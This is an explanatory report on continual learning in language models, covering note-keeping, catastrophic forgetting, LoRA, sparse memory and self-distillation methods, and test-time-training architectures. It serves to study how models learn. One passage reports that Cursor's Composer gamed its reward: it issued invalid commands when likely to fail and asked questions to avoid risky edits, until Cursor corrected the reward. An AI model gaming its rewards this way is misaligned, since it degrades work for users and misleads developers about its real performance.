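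In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a 13-billion-weight model they trained on English text from before 1931. They showed models of this kind some functions written in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and all their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

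Performance on this test improved slowly but steadily as the models got larger, which gives Byrnes's opponent some support. But the filtering was imperfect: the 13-billion-weight model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so traces of later knowledge may have improved its performance. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another historical model that could be given a similar test.

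In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether small models could discover the concept of zero. They trained the models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The models then failed on problems such as 3 − 3 = 0, although they did well when the researchers left out a different digit. Changing the weights did work here, since further training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the models substantially. Models that had first trained on ordinary English needed about half as many examples. But nobody had explained zero to the models in their context, so the study did not test whether they could learn the concept by reading about it.

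Larger models clearly can use some new knowledge from a text. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts containing material that models had almost certainly not seen, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone system. The best model they tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1%. Models did worst, at 11.8% on average, where they had to work out a law from data or simulate a complex environment. Much newer models would probably score higher. But an invented legal system still has courts and precedents, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that models can learn subjects whose basic concepts are unfamiliar.

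Many of the failures on CL-bench came from models ignoring information in their context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve elaborate methods of handling the context gave only limited gains over simply putting the whole text in the window.

### Whether notes are enough for most jobs

Few jobs require learning a new branch of mathematics from scratch. A new employee at an accounting firm mostly needs to know which clients pay late, where the files are and how the partners like their reports. A model that already understands accounting could read all of this in its notes. Byrnes's opponent made a similar argument about automating AI research, saying that the statistics and programming it requires are already in the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the idea to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. In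 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reported.

Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for notes. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it runs out of room in 50 days. With ten weeks between versions, as for Claude Fable 5.1, that would be about three weeks before the next version arrived. The model could avoid this by writing 700 tokens per task, or by keeping details in files and only a list of those files in the window. The next version could then take over the notes and condense them.

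Developers could also train models to write better notes. Under one untested proposal, a model would finish a task and write notes for fresh copies of itself. Its reward would depend on how well the copies do, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Most copies would get similar tasks, but a few would get unrelated ones, to teach the model when to ignore a note.

Notes take little space to store, but using them takes a lot of computation. By the end of the 50 days in our example, the model would be loading almost 500,000 tokens of notes for each of ten daily tasks, or nearly five million tokens a day, though software can reuse some of the computation. Notes may also work less well than the full record. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, models that kept their earlier work in the context ranked above the same models with a notepad.

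Notes can also get worse as the model revises them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes *context collapse*, in which a model that rewrites all its notes after each task eventually replaces them with a much shorter summary, and its performance drops sharply. A safer method is to store the notes as separate entries and add, keep or delete them one by one.

Even a system with fixed weights can therefore suffer something like catastrophic forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers had a small open model use software tools, then answer questions about finance, then answer questions about biology. One method revised the model's written instructions at each stage but didn't change its weights. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the method revised the instructions for biology. Keeping separate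 instructions for each subject would prevent this failure, as long as the harness could identify the subject.

The results were better when the model operated apps and its earlier actions had lasting consequences. In that setting, a growing list of lessons helped regardless of how long the chain of tasks was, although the model still succeeded less often on longer chains.

A wrong note can mislead the model in every session that loads it, but a user can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A firm that worries about mistakes or confidential information may therefore prefer notes even if training would make the model more capable.

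Context can hold examples as well as rules, which helps when knowledge is hard to write down, as in Patel's example of the saxophone. A biologist who can't say how she tells a macrophage from a dot that looks like one can still save 30 labelled pictures for the model to compare with each new slide. But if the distinction takes 5,000 pictures to learn, the model would have to process them all again for every slide, or pick out a few and risk missing the relevant ones. It then makes more sense to train on the pictures once and store the result in the weights.

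## Updating a model's weights without erasing what it knew

Fine-tuning a model on the biologist's 5,000 labelled pictures would probably teach it to recognise macrophages, but could also make it worse at arithmetic or programming. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the sums it had learned first. When they imitated a memory experiment in which people gradually forget an old list of words while learning a new one, the network again forgot abruptly. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still found that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another.

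### Two tasks and two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), so w₁ must be 1 and w₂ can be anything. Suppose the network has learned task A with weights (1, 0). Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ must be 0. The network currently outputs 1 for that input.

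Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that weight multiplies. Both inputs are 1 in task B, so both weights fall by the same amount at every step. The first step moves them from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), and training ends at (0.5, −0.5), where the error on B is zero.

| Weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before training on B | 1 | 1 |
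| (0.5, −0.5), after training on B | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The network has learned B but got worse at A, although the weights (1, −1) solve both. Training did not find these weights because the examples of B contain no information about A. It moved to (0.5, −0.5) instead, the pair nearest to the starting weights that solves B.

Researchers call keeping old knowledge *stability* and taking in new knowledge *plasticity*. Freezing both weights would give the network perfect stability and no plasticity. Stopping halfway through the training on B, at (0.75, −0.25), would leave an error of 0.25 on A and 0.5 on B. Along this path, every improvement on B increases the error on A. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks but are not on the path, so this conflict comes from the training method, and a better method could avoid it. Some conflicts are unavoidable. If a task C required an output of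 1 on the input (0, 1), w₂ would have to be 1, and no pair of weights could solve all three tasks. A bigger network has more capacity, but the amount is still finite.

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. If we train the damaged network on A again, only w₁ changes, because the second input is 0, and the weights become (1, −0.5). Training on B then gives (0.75, −0.75), and training on A again gives (1, −0.75). Each round halves the remaining error on B, and after ten rounds the network has almost reached (1, −1). Pretraining benefits from the same effect because it mixes many kinds of examples.

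Replay takes more computation as lessons accumulate. If each of 100 updates repeats all the earlier lessons, the network trains on 5,050 lessons instead of 100. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, consider replay hard to scale for this reason. They add that the right mixture of data is difficult to choose because today's models go through several rounds of training. A developer can replay a small sample of earlier lessons, but has to guess which abilities the model might lose.

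Another remedy is to protect the weights that old tasks depend on. Task A doesn't use w₂, so if we hold w₁ fixed and train only w₂, training moves the network straight to (1, −1). Elastic weight consolidation, a similar but less strict method from 2017, estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Protecting weights is harder in a language model, where the same weights serve many tasks.

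Pretraining also offers some protection. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 workshop summary, describes an experimenter who reduced forgetting by first training a network on many items similar to the ones it would learn later. Large language models still forget, even though they have had far more of this kind of training.

### Small added weights

Most attempts to update an existing language model cheaply use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

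W′ = W + αBA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number called the rank, and α is a scaling factor. A square matrix with 4,096 rows contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers call the added weights an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

Freezing W doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use. If we froze the two-weight network at (1, 0) and trained an addition to it, the addition would be (−0.5, −0.5) and the output on task A would again be 0.5. LoRA limits the kinds of changes training can make, which may or may not preserve the old abilities.

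In experiments, LoRA usually preserves some of the earlier abilities that a model would otherwise lose. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities and a LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.559 and 0.567. LoRA also learned less of the new material, so it might have forgotten less only because it had changed less. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both models had learned the new task equally well. This advantage disappeared at high learning rates, where LoRA sometimes forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on changes likely to harm old abilities,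 which preserved about four percentage points of the performance that plain LoRA lost.

A separate adapter for each subject would stop the lessons from overwriting each other, but what the model learned about finance couldn't help it with biology, and some requests involve both.

### Changing only the memory slots a fact uses

Lin and colleagues tried to find a language model's equivalent of w₂, meaning weights that the new lesson uses and old abilities mostly don't. They replaced a middle layer of a small model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots that best match its current activations, 32 at a time, and adds their contents to its calculation. This resembles attention, except that the slots contain weights, so whatever training writes there stays.

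To teach the model a fact, the researchers run text about it through the model and count how often it reads each slot. They compare these counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, using a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (share of reads that went to this slot) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of ordinary batches, and n is the number in which the model read the slot at least once. Suppose one slot receives 0.5% of the reads but is also read in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is about 0.0005. Another slot receives only 0.2% of the reads but is read in only four ordinary batches, so it scores about 0.0106, or 20 times as much. The first slot probably helps with something general, such as grammar. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

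The researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, paraphrasing each fact many times. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well. Learning some facts required changing only 25 memory slots.

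The model in this experiment had the memory layer from the start, but existing models don't have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory layers to a model after pretraining, again with little forgetting. In the paper's comparison, the model learned less with full fine-tuning, which also severely damaged its mathematical reasoning.

Isolated facts are probably the easiest case for this method. The name of a cat in a television series has little to do with the rest of the model's knowledge, whereas a better way of finding bugs should change how it handles thousands of programs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a system could look facts up instead, and say they eventually want agents to get better at work such as programming through experience.

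### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers teach models most skills either by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, or by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to reproduce answers they supply. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-weight language model by each method on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, particularly in mathematics, where it occurred even when the model improved only slightly.

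The explanation in *RL's Razor* involves *KL divergence*, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible outputs. One version of it is

D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where p is the probability of an output before training and q is its probability afterwards. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The model gives the first 45% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and is wrong the other half. It could reach a perfect score by doubling both, to 90% and 10%, which gives D = 0.69. But if the supplied training data always contains the second answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving that answer every time, and D is then 3.0. Both models would be perfect at the new task, but the second would have changed much more.

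Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it only works with answers the model already gives. To test whether the size of the change affects forgetting, the researchers trained a tiny network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about recognising clothes. By itself, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

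They also constructed training answers that were all correct and as close as possible to the tiny network's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the important difference between the two methods is how far they move the model's behaviour, and that a developer with suitable answers can limit forgetting without using rewards.

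The same tendency makes reinforcement learning a poor way to teach facts. Suppose a model has to learn a laboratory's four-digit billing code. A training example can state the code in one line. A model that guesses at random and is told only whether each guess is right needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get it. Reinforcement learning works better for a skill at which the model already succeeds occasionally, because training can make those successes common and then build on them. Over many steps a model can improve far beyond its starting ability, as AlphaZero did, but each step has to start from something the model can already do.

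### A model that teaches itself from an example

In many jobs there is no automatic score, but someone can show the model a good answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such demonstrations while keeping the model close to its existing behaviour. Their method uses two copies of the same model, a student that sees only the question and a teacher that also sees an expert's answer in its context window. It works as follows:

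1. The student writes its own answer.
2. At each token, the teacher computes which tokens it would consider likely at that point.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats.

The student eventually behaves as if the demonstration were in its context. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with seven billion weights solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with a demonstration in its context. The teacher mostly didn't copy the expert's wording, and its behaviour stayed closer to the original model's, with about half the KL divergence of a model after supervised fine-tuning.

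The researchers then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept its earlier skills while it learned new ones. Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. After training this way on material it had never seen about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

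Self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't fully prevent forgetting. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text.

A more basic limit is that the teacher can pass on only what it understands from its context. A model with three billion weights was too poor a teacher, and did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation did better than supervised fine-tuning by four percentage points for a model with seven billion weights, and by seven points for one twice that size. If Byrnes is right that a model couldn't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, self-distillation from the whole book would fail for the same reason. Learning one chapter at a time might still work, if having the first chapter in its weights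 helped the model understand the second. That would be an advantage over notes, but the three-skill experiment doesn't test it, because medicine doesn't build on tool use.

### Turning a document into training data or weights

Training a model on a new text often teaches it little of the content. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained their model directly on the articles about disasters, it got 9% of the questions completely right. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a seven-billion-weight model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of short passages before seeing the passages, and 33.5% after training on each one.

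The SEAL method trains a model to write better study material. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of what follows from it. The software trains a separate LoRA adapter on each version, then asks the adapted model questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It then trains the model to write material like the most successful version. After two rounds, the adapted model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, slightly more than with material written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

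*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle rewrite its harness or any other part of its learning procedure, whereas SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings such as the learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5% of the settings a one-billion-weight model chose for simple ARC-AGI puzzles led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without that training. But the researchers tested only eight puzzles, all of which they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

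SEAL is slow because testing each piece of study material takes 30 to 45 seconds. The two rounds used 50 passages each and five versions per passage, so running the tests one after another would take about four to six hours. SEAL also doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined. By contrast, training on the material for 200 passages in a single run gave 43.8%, not much below the result for one passage at a time. When the model doesn't need to learn something immediately, it may be better to collect new material and train on it together than to update the model after each lesson.

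*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, on a large number of documents with questions and answers. The hypernetwork learns to read a document and produce an adapter that makes the main model answer as it would with the document in its context. It can then produce an adapter for a new document after reading it once, without further training, and the main model can use the adapter immediately.

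On short passages, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its context. In a smaller comparison, Doc-to-LoRA took about a tenth of a second and reached 87%, while ordinary training on 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes and reached 65%. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary training would outperform Doc-to-LoRA with many hundreds of questions. Doc-to-LoRA also found a four-digit number hidden in documents of up to 40,000 tokens with almost perfect accuracy, although the main model's context window held only 8,000.

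An adapter of this kind stores a compressed version of a document but doesn't teach the original model anything lasting. The method leaves that model unchanged, and the hypernetwork doesn't get better at producing adapters as it processes more documents. A system that had read 500 documents would have to choose among 500 adapters or find a way to combine them. Charakorn and colleagues combine adapters for parts of one long document, which is a start, but 500 documents may contradict each other.

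### After hundreds of small updates

A deployed assistant might need far more than three updates. If our programmer corrects it ten times each working day and every correction changes its weights, it will have had 500 updates after ten weeks. In September, Patel (2026) discussed the future of such training in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* with Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

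In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation, 张 writes that O'Neill said frequent small updates for one company and one task lead to catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred rounds. O'Neill said this happens with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, the family of methods that includes self-distillation. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a controlled experiment. It is compatible with the good results on three skills, since a loss too small to notice after three updates could be serious after 300.

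O'Neill thought reinforcement learning preserved general abilities better because it changes the weights very little, and that for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. *RL's Razor* only partly supports his first claim, because in its experiments the change in the model's behaviour reliably predicted forgetting but the size of the weight changes did not. His second claim seems right for facts. For skills, he gave a more hopeful figure, saying that a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%. At 0.5%, a model needs about 200 attempts for its first success, which is practical for many computer tasks.

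Millidge said that a model which keeps training from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers go back and train a new base model. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn *loss of plasticity*, and some have designed networks to avoid it. Schulman said that reinforcement learning also makes models' output less varied, so they keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories. Tests that only mark answers right or wrong would not detect this loss of variety.

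The three expected the time between new versions to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour. O'Neill gave the example of Composer, the software company Cursor's programming model. He said Cursor tests a new version every five hours, releases it if it is better and otherwise discards it.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's own account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, largely agrees, but it gives five hours as the shortest interval rather than a fixed schedule. It also describes the pre-release test as a check for significant regressions, an easier standard than proving that the new version is better. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and derives rewards from their reactions, such as whether they keep the model's code. It then adjusts all the weights with reinforcement learning and runs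 the tests.

This process improved Composer 1.5 in a comparison on real users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor needed only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the next batch of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

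Learning from real users also gave Composer new ways to get undeserved rewards. Cursor threw out examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. Retraining the model every few hours spreads such habits quickly, but it also lets the developer remove them quickly.

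Composer shows that a company can change a deployed model's weights several times a day. But one programmer's complaint about a folder is a tiny part of the billions of tokens it learns from, so it is not an example of learning quickly from little data. Cursor wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would be closer to what our programmer needs, but it would have far less data for those updates.

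A programming model can also forget more than a general assistant can and still be useful. Sequoia Capital reports that Cursor built Composer on an open-source model and specialised it because the company believed that weights have limited capacity and that Composer should use all of it for software engineering. Few of Cursor's customers would mind if the model became worse at writing poems.

### From small experiments to leading models

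The newer methods have worked mostly on models far smaller than today's best.

| Method | Weights in the language models tested | Evidence on keeping earlier lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts in sequence, with little loss of other knowledge |
| Self-distillation | 3 to 14 billion | Three skills in sequence, with little loss |
| SEAL | 1 and 7 billion | A series of passages, with gradual loss |
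| Doc-to-LoRA | 2 to 7 billion | A separate adapter for each document |

Some of these methods could work better with larger models. Self-distillation improved with size because a larger model learns more from an example in its context, and bigger networks with more pretraining also tend to forget less. But a leading model has many more abilities to lose, along with the results of its safety training, and no set of tests covers all of them, so a developer might discover a loss only when a customer complains.

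The best evidence from a large commercial model is for reinforcement learning on deployment data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's model, beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on a test of programming agents. So frequent retraining is practical for a competitive model, at least in one field with plentiful feedback. Cursor's published gains are a few per cent and come from data pooled from all users, so they don't show that a leading model could learn one firm's practices from a few hundred corrections.

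Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who led the LoRA and sparse memory studies, are now trying to do that commercially. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes their company, Engram, which wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the firm like someone who has worked there for several years. To succeed, Engram will have to preserve the model's general abilities through hundreds of small updates, which O'Neill says now damage them.

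## Model designs built to keep learning during use

Engram and the other teams in the previous section have to fit new lessons into networks whose developers expected the weights to stay fixed after training. Since 2024, other researchers have built several models in which certain weights change whenever the model processes text, and have trained the rest of the network to use those changes well. These models process long texts with little compute, but mostly lose what they learned when the text ends.

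### A layer that trains on its input

Attention gets slower as a text grows. A *recurrent network* instead compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, called the hidden state. This takes less computation but loses detail. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) made the hidden state a small model and trained it on the text as it came in. This builds test-time training, which helped with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, into the network itself.

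For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It then updates the small model's weights W and uses them to produce an output:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁), where ℓ(W) = (f(k; W) − v)²

output = f(q; Wₜ)

Here f(k; W) is the small model's prediction of the value, and ℓ is the squared error of that prediction. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the layer moves W in the opposite direction by an amount that depends on the step size η.

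Suppose the small model computes w₁k₁ + w₂k₂, with both weights starting at zero. The step size is 0.25. The first statement in the text is that request-handling code goes in folder 1, the second is that tests go in folder 2, and the third repeats the first. For simplicity, each statement counts as one token.

| Token | Key | Value | Guess before the update | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
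| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, 1) |

A query about request-handling code, (1, 0), now returns 0.75, and each further mention would halve the remaining error. The memory is still two numbers however long the text gets, so a thousand different facts would have to share them. Pretraining sets the starting weights and how the layer turns tokens into keys, values and queries, which in effect determines what the layer stores.

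Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't imitate a long chain of weight changes, each depending on the one before. These layers do make such changes. The simplest version, however, calculates every step from the starting weights, and Sun and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to linear attention, an existing method. Their largest single improvement came from updating the weights after every 16 tokens, so that later steps started from the updated weights. In a model with 125 million weights, this reduced *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35.

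They tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The models' predictions kept improving as they read further, as a transformer's do, while the predictions of Mamba, a popular recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. This shows that the layers make use of a long text, but learning a job requires much more than predicting the next word of a book.

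### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

At Google, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to the update:

Sₜ = mSₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ = (1 − α)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient is called "surprise" because it is large when the text differs from what the memory predicts. Momentum carries a fraction, m, of each change over to the next token. If m is 0.5, a surprising token changes a weight by 1, and the next two tokens are entirely predictable, the weight changes by another 0.5 and then 0.25. The idea comes from human memory, in which a surprising event can make a whole episode memorable.

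The last term, α, is the share of the memory that the model erases at each token. The model sets α, m and η according to the token it is reading, so it can keep everything (α = 0) or, when the subject changes, clear the memory (α = 1). Even a constant α of 0.01 would leave only 37% of a memory after 100 tokens.

The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. The largest averaged 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. On one test of finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, Titans scored 95.2% and a version of Sun and colleagues' layer scored zero. Removing forgetting lowered the memory's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead lowered it to 87.1%.

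These results warrant some caution. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the original results were hard to reproduce because the Titans team had not released its code and had left several design choices unclear.

### Fast and slow weights in HOPE

In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every token, while the *feed-forward layers*, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding memory between these two extremes, using a chain of feed-forward layers that update at different intervals. The proposal is based partly on an analogy with the brain's fast and slow rhythms.

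Suppose one layer updates every 500 tokens, another every 2,000 and a third every 8,000. The fastest layer picks up new material quickly but also overwrites it quickly. A short digression has little effect on the slowest layer because it updates so rarely. If the fastest layer loses something useful, a slower one may still have it.

The team's HOPE model combines such a chain with a modified Titans memory. As it reads, this memory also learns how to produce its keys and values, how large its update steps should be and how much to forget. With 1.3 billion weights, HOPE averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer.

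To test continual learning, the researchers converted existing Llama 3 models, the larger with eight billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In the most informative test, a model processed material on two little-used languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated from both into English. A model that relied on its context window did well with only one language, but with both it did little better than it would have from pretraining alone. Even after processing both, HOPE with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's single-language results.

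This is good evidence that slower layers can protect one lesson from the next, but it covers only two lessons in sequence. HOPE is worse than a transformer at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens, HOPE found it 24.8% of the time and a transformer 40.8%. With several such items to keep apart, HOPE scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. A version of HOPE that kept full attention did about as well as the transformer on both tests, which suggests that weights that change during use work better alongside attention than in place of it.

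### Preparing a whole model to learn from a text

Titans and Sun and colleagues' layers learn to match keys with values, which may or may not help the model write better text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped this intermediate task. Their model continues its pretraining while it reads:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens.
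2. It compares the predictions with the actual text and takes one training step.
3. The step changes feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. A second feed-forward layer beside each of them stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pretraining.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

Pretraining prepares the model for these updates by optimising how well it predicts after them, rather than before. In a small demonstration, updating made a network trained this way almost as good as one with full attention, but hardly helped a conventionally trained network.

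The largest model had three billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling details. When the researchers hid a password, a number or an identifier in a text of that length, the transformer found them 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, respectively. Their own model found them 6%, 5% and 3% of the time. Training compresses the text into the weights, and the model loses details that don't help it predict what comes next. Such a model might learn the general style of our programmer's project but lose the one sentence about where files go.

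The preparation also took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training at 8,000 tokens, a typical length for pretraining. Tandon and colleagues suggest preparing a model that has already finished ordinary pretraining, which would avoid most of the extra time.

### What is left when the text ends

Continual learning depends on the changed weights surviving into the next session, and in these designs they mostly don't. Sun and colleagues' layer starts every text from the same weights. Tandon and colleagues left documents shorter than 8,000 tokens out of pretraining, partly because having to reset the changed layers between documents slows training. *Nested Learning* classifies test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, because what the model acquires "does not persist once the current context is removed".

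HOPE comes closer to lasting learning because it is meant to remove the distinction between training and use. But in one version of its memory, the faster layers also return to their starting values at the end of a context. Its language test shows that the model can retain a first lesson after a second one, but does not show whether that lesson would survive a month of unrelated work.

Nothing in the equations requires a reset. A developer could save the changed weights when the programmer logs off and load them the next morning, much as a harness saves notes. In a smaller version of Tandon and colleagues' model, 88 million weights change, which would take up about 176 megabytes per user at two bytes each. Each user would have their own model, so one user's corrections couldn't affect another's. There is a little evidence that skipping the reset helps. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot-control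 experiment in which test-time training improved results much more without one.

A text of 128,000 tokens involves only 128 updates. An assistant that processed half a million tokens a day would make 25,000 updates in 50 working days, far more than its training prepared it for. The changes might add up until it worked badly, even if each update was harmless by itself.

It might also learn the wrong things, because it trains on predicting text, including text it wrote itself. If the assistant puts five files in the wrong folder before the programmer objects, the updates train it to predict the five mistakes as well as the objection. Tandon and colleagues tested this kind of self-training only briefly, by having their models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens. The results were reasonable, but those passages don't contain mistakes that someone later corrects.

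### How a network loses the ability to learn

A network that keeps training without being reset may also become worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reinforcement-learning problems. As training continued on new material, deep networks trained with standard methods gradually learned less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened across many variations in the network and the learning method. This loss of plasticity would stop a system from building on its skills, even if it forgot none of them.

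A network can lose plasticity when some of its units stop responding. For example, a unit might output 2x − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise, where x is between 0 and 1. If training on one task changes the formula to 2x − 3, the unit outputs zero for every x. Small changes to its weights then no longer affect the network's error, so ordinary training never adjusts them again. After many tasks, a network could have a lot of these dead units.

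Rich Sutton, who co-wrote the study, gives a more general explanation in his interview with Sequoia Capital. A network's random starting weights give training a variety of units to work with, but later training uses up this variety. The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network as usual but keeps giving a few little-used units new random weights. Training then strengthens the ones that prove useful. If a new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, adding it doesn't immediately change what the network does.

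The experiments support this remedy for image recognition and control, but they don't show how soon a large language model would need it. Beren Millidge's remark that repeatedly trained models eventually stop improving suggests that the problem occurs in language models. Judging units by how much the network has used them lately could also make a unit look useless when it is needed only rarely, such as for annual tax returns.

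### Sutton and Javed's plan for Oak Lab

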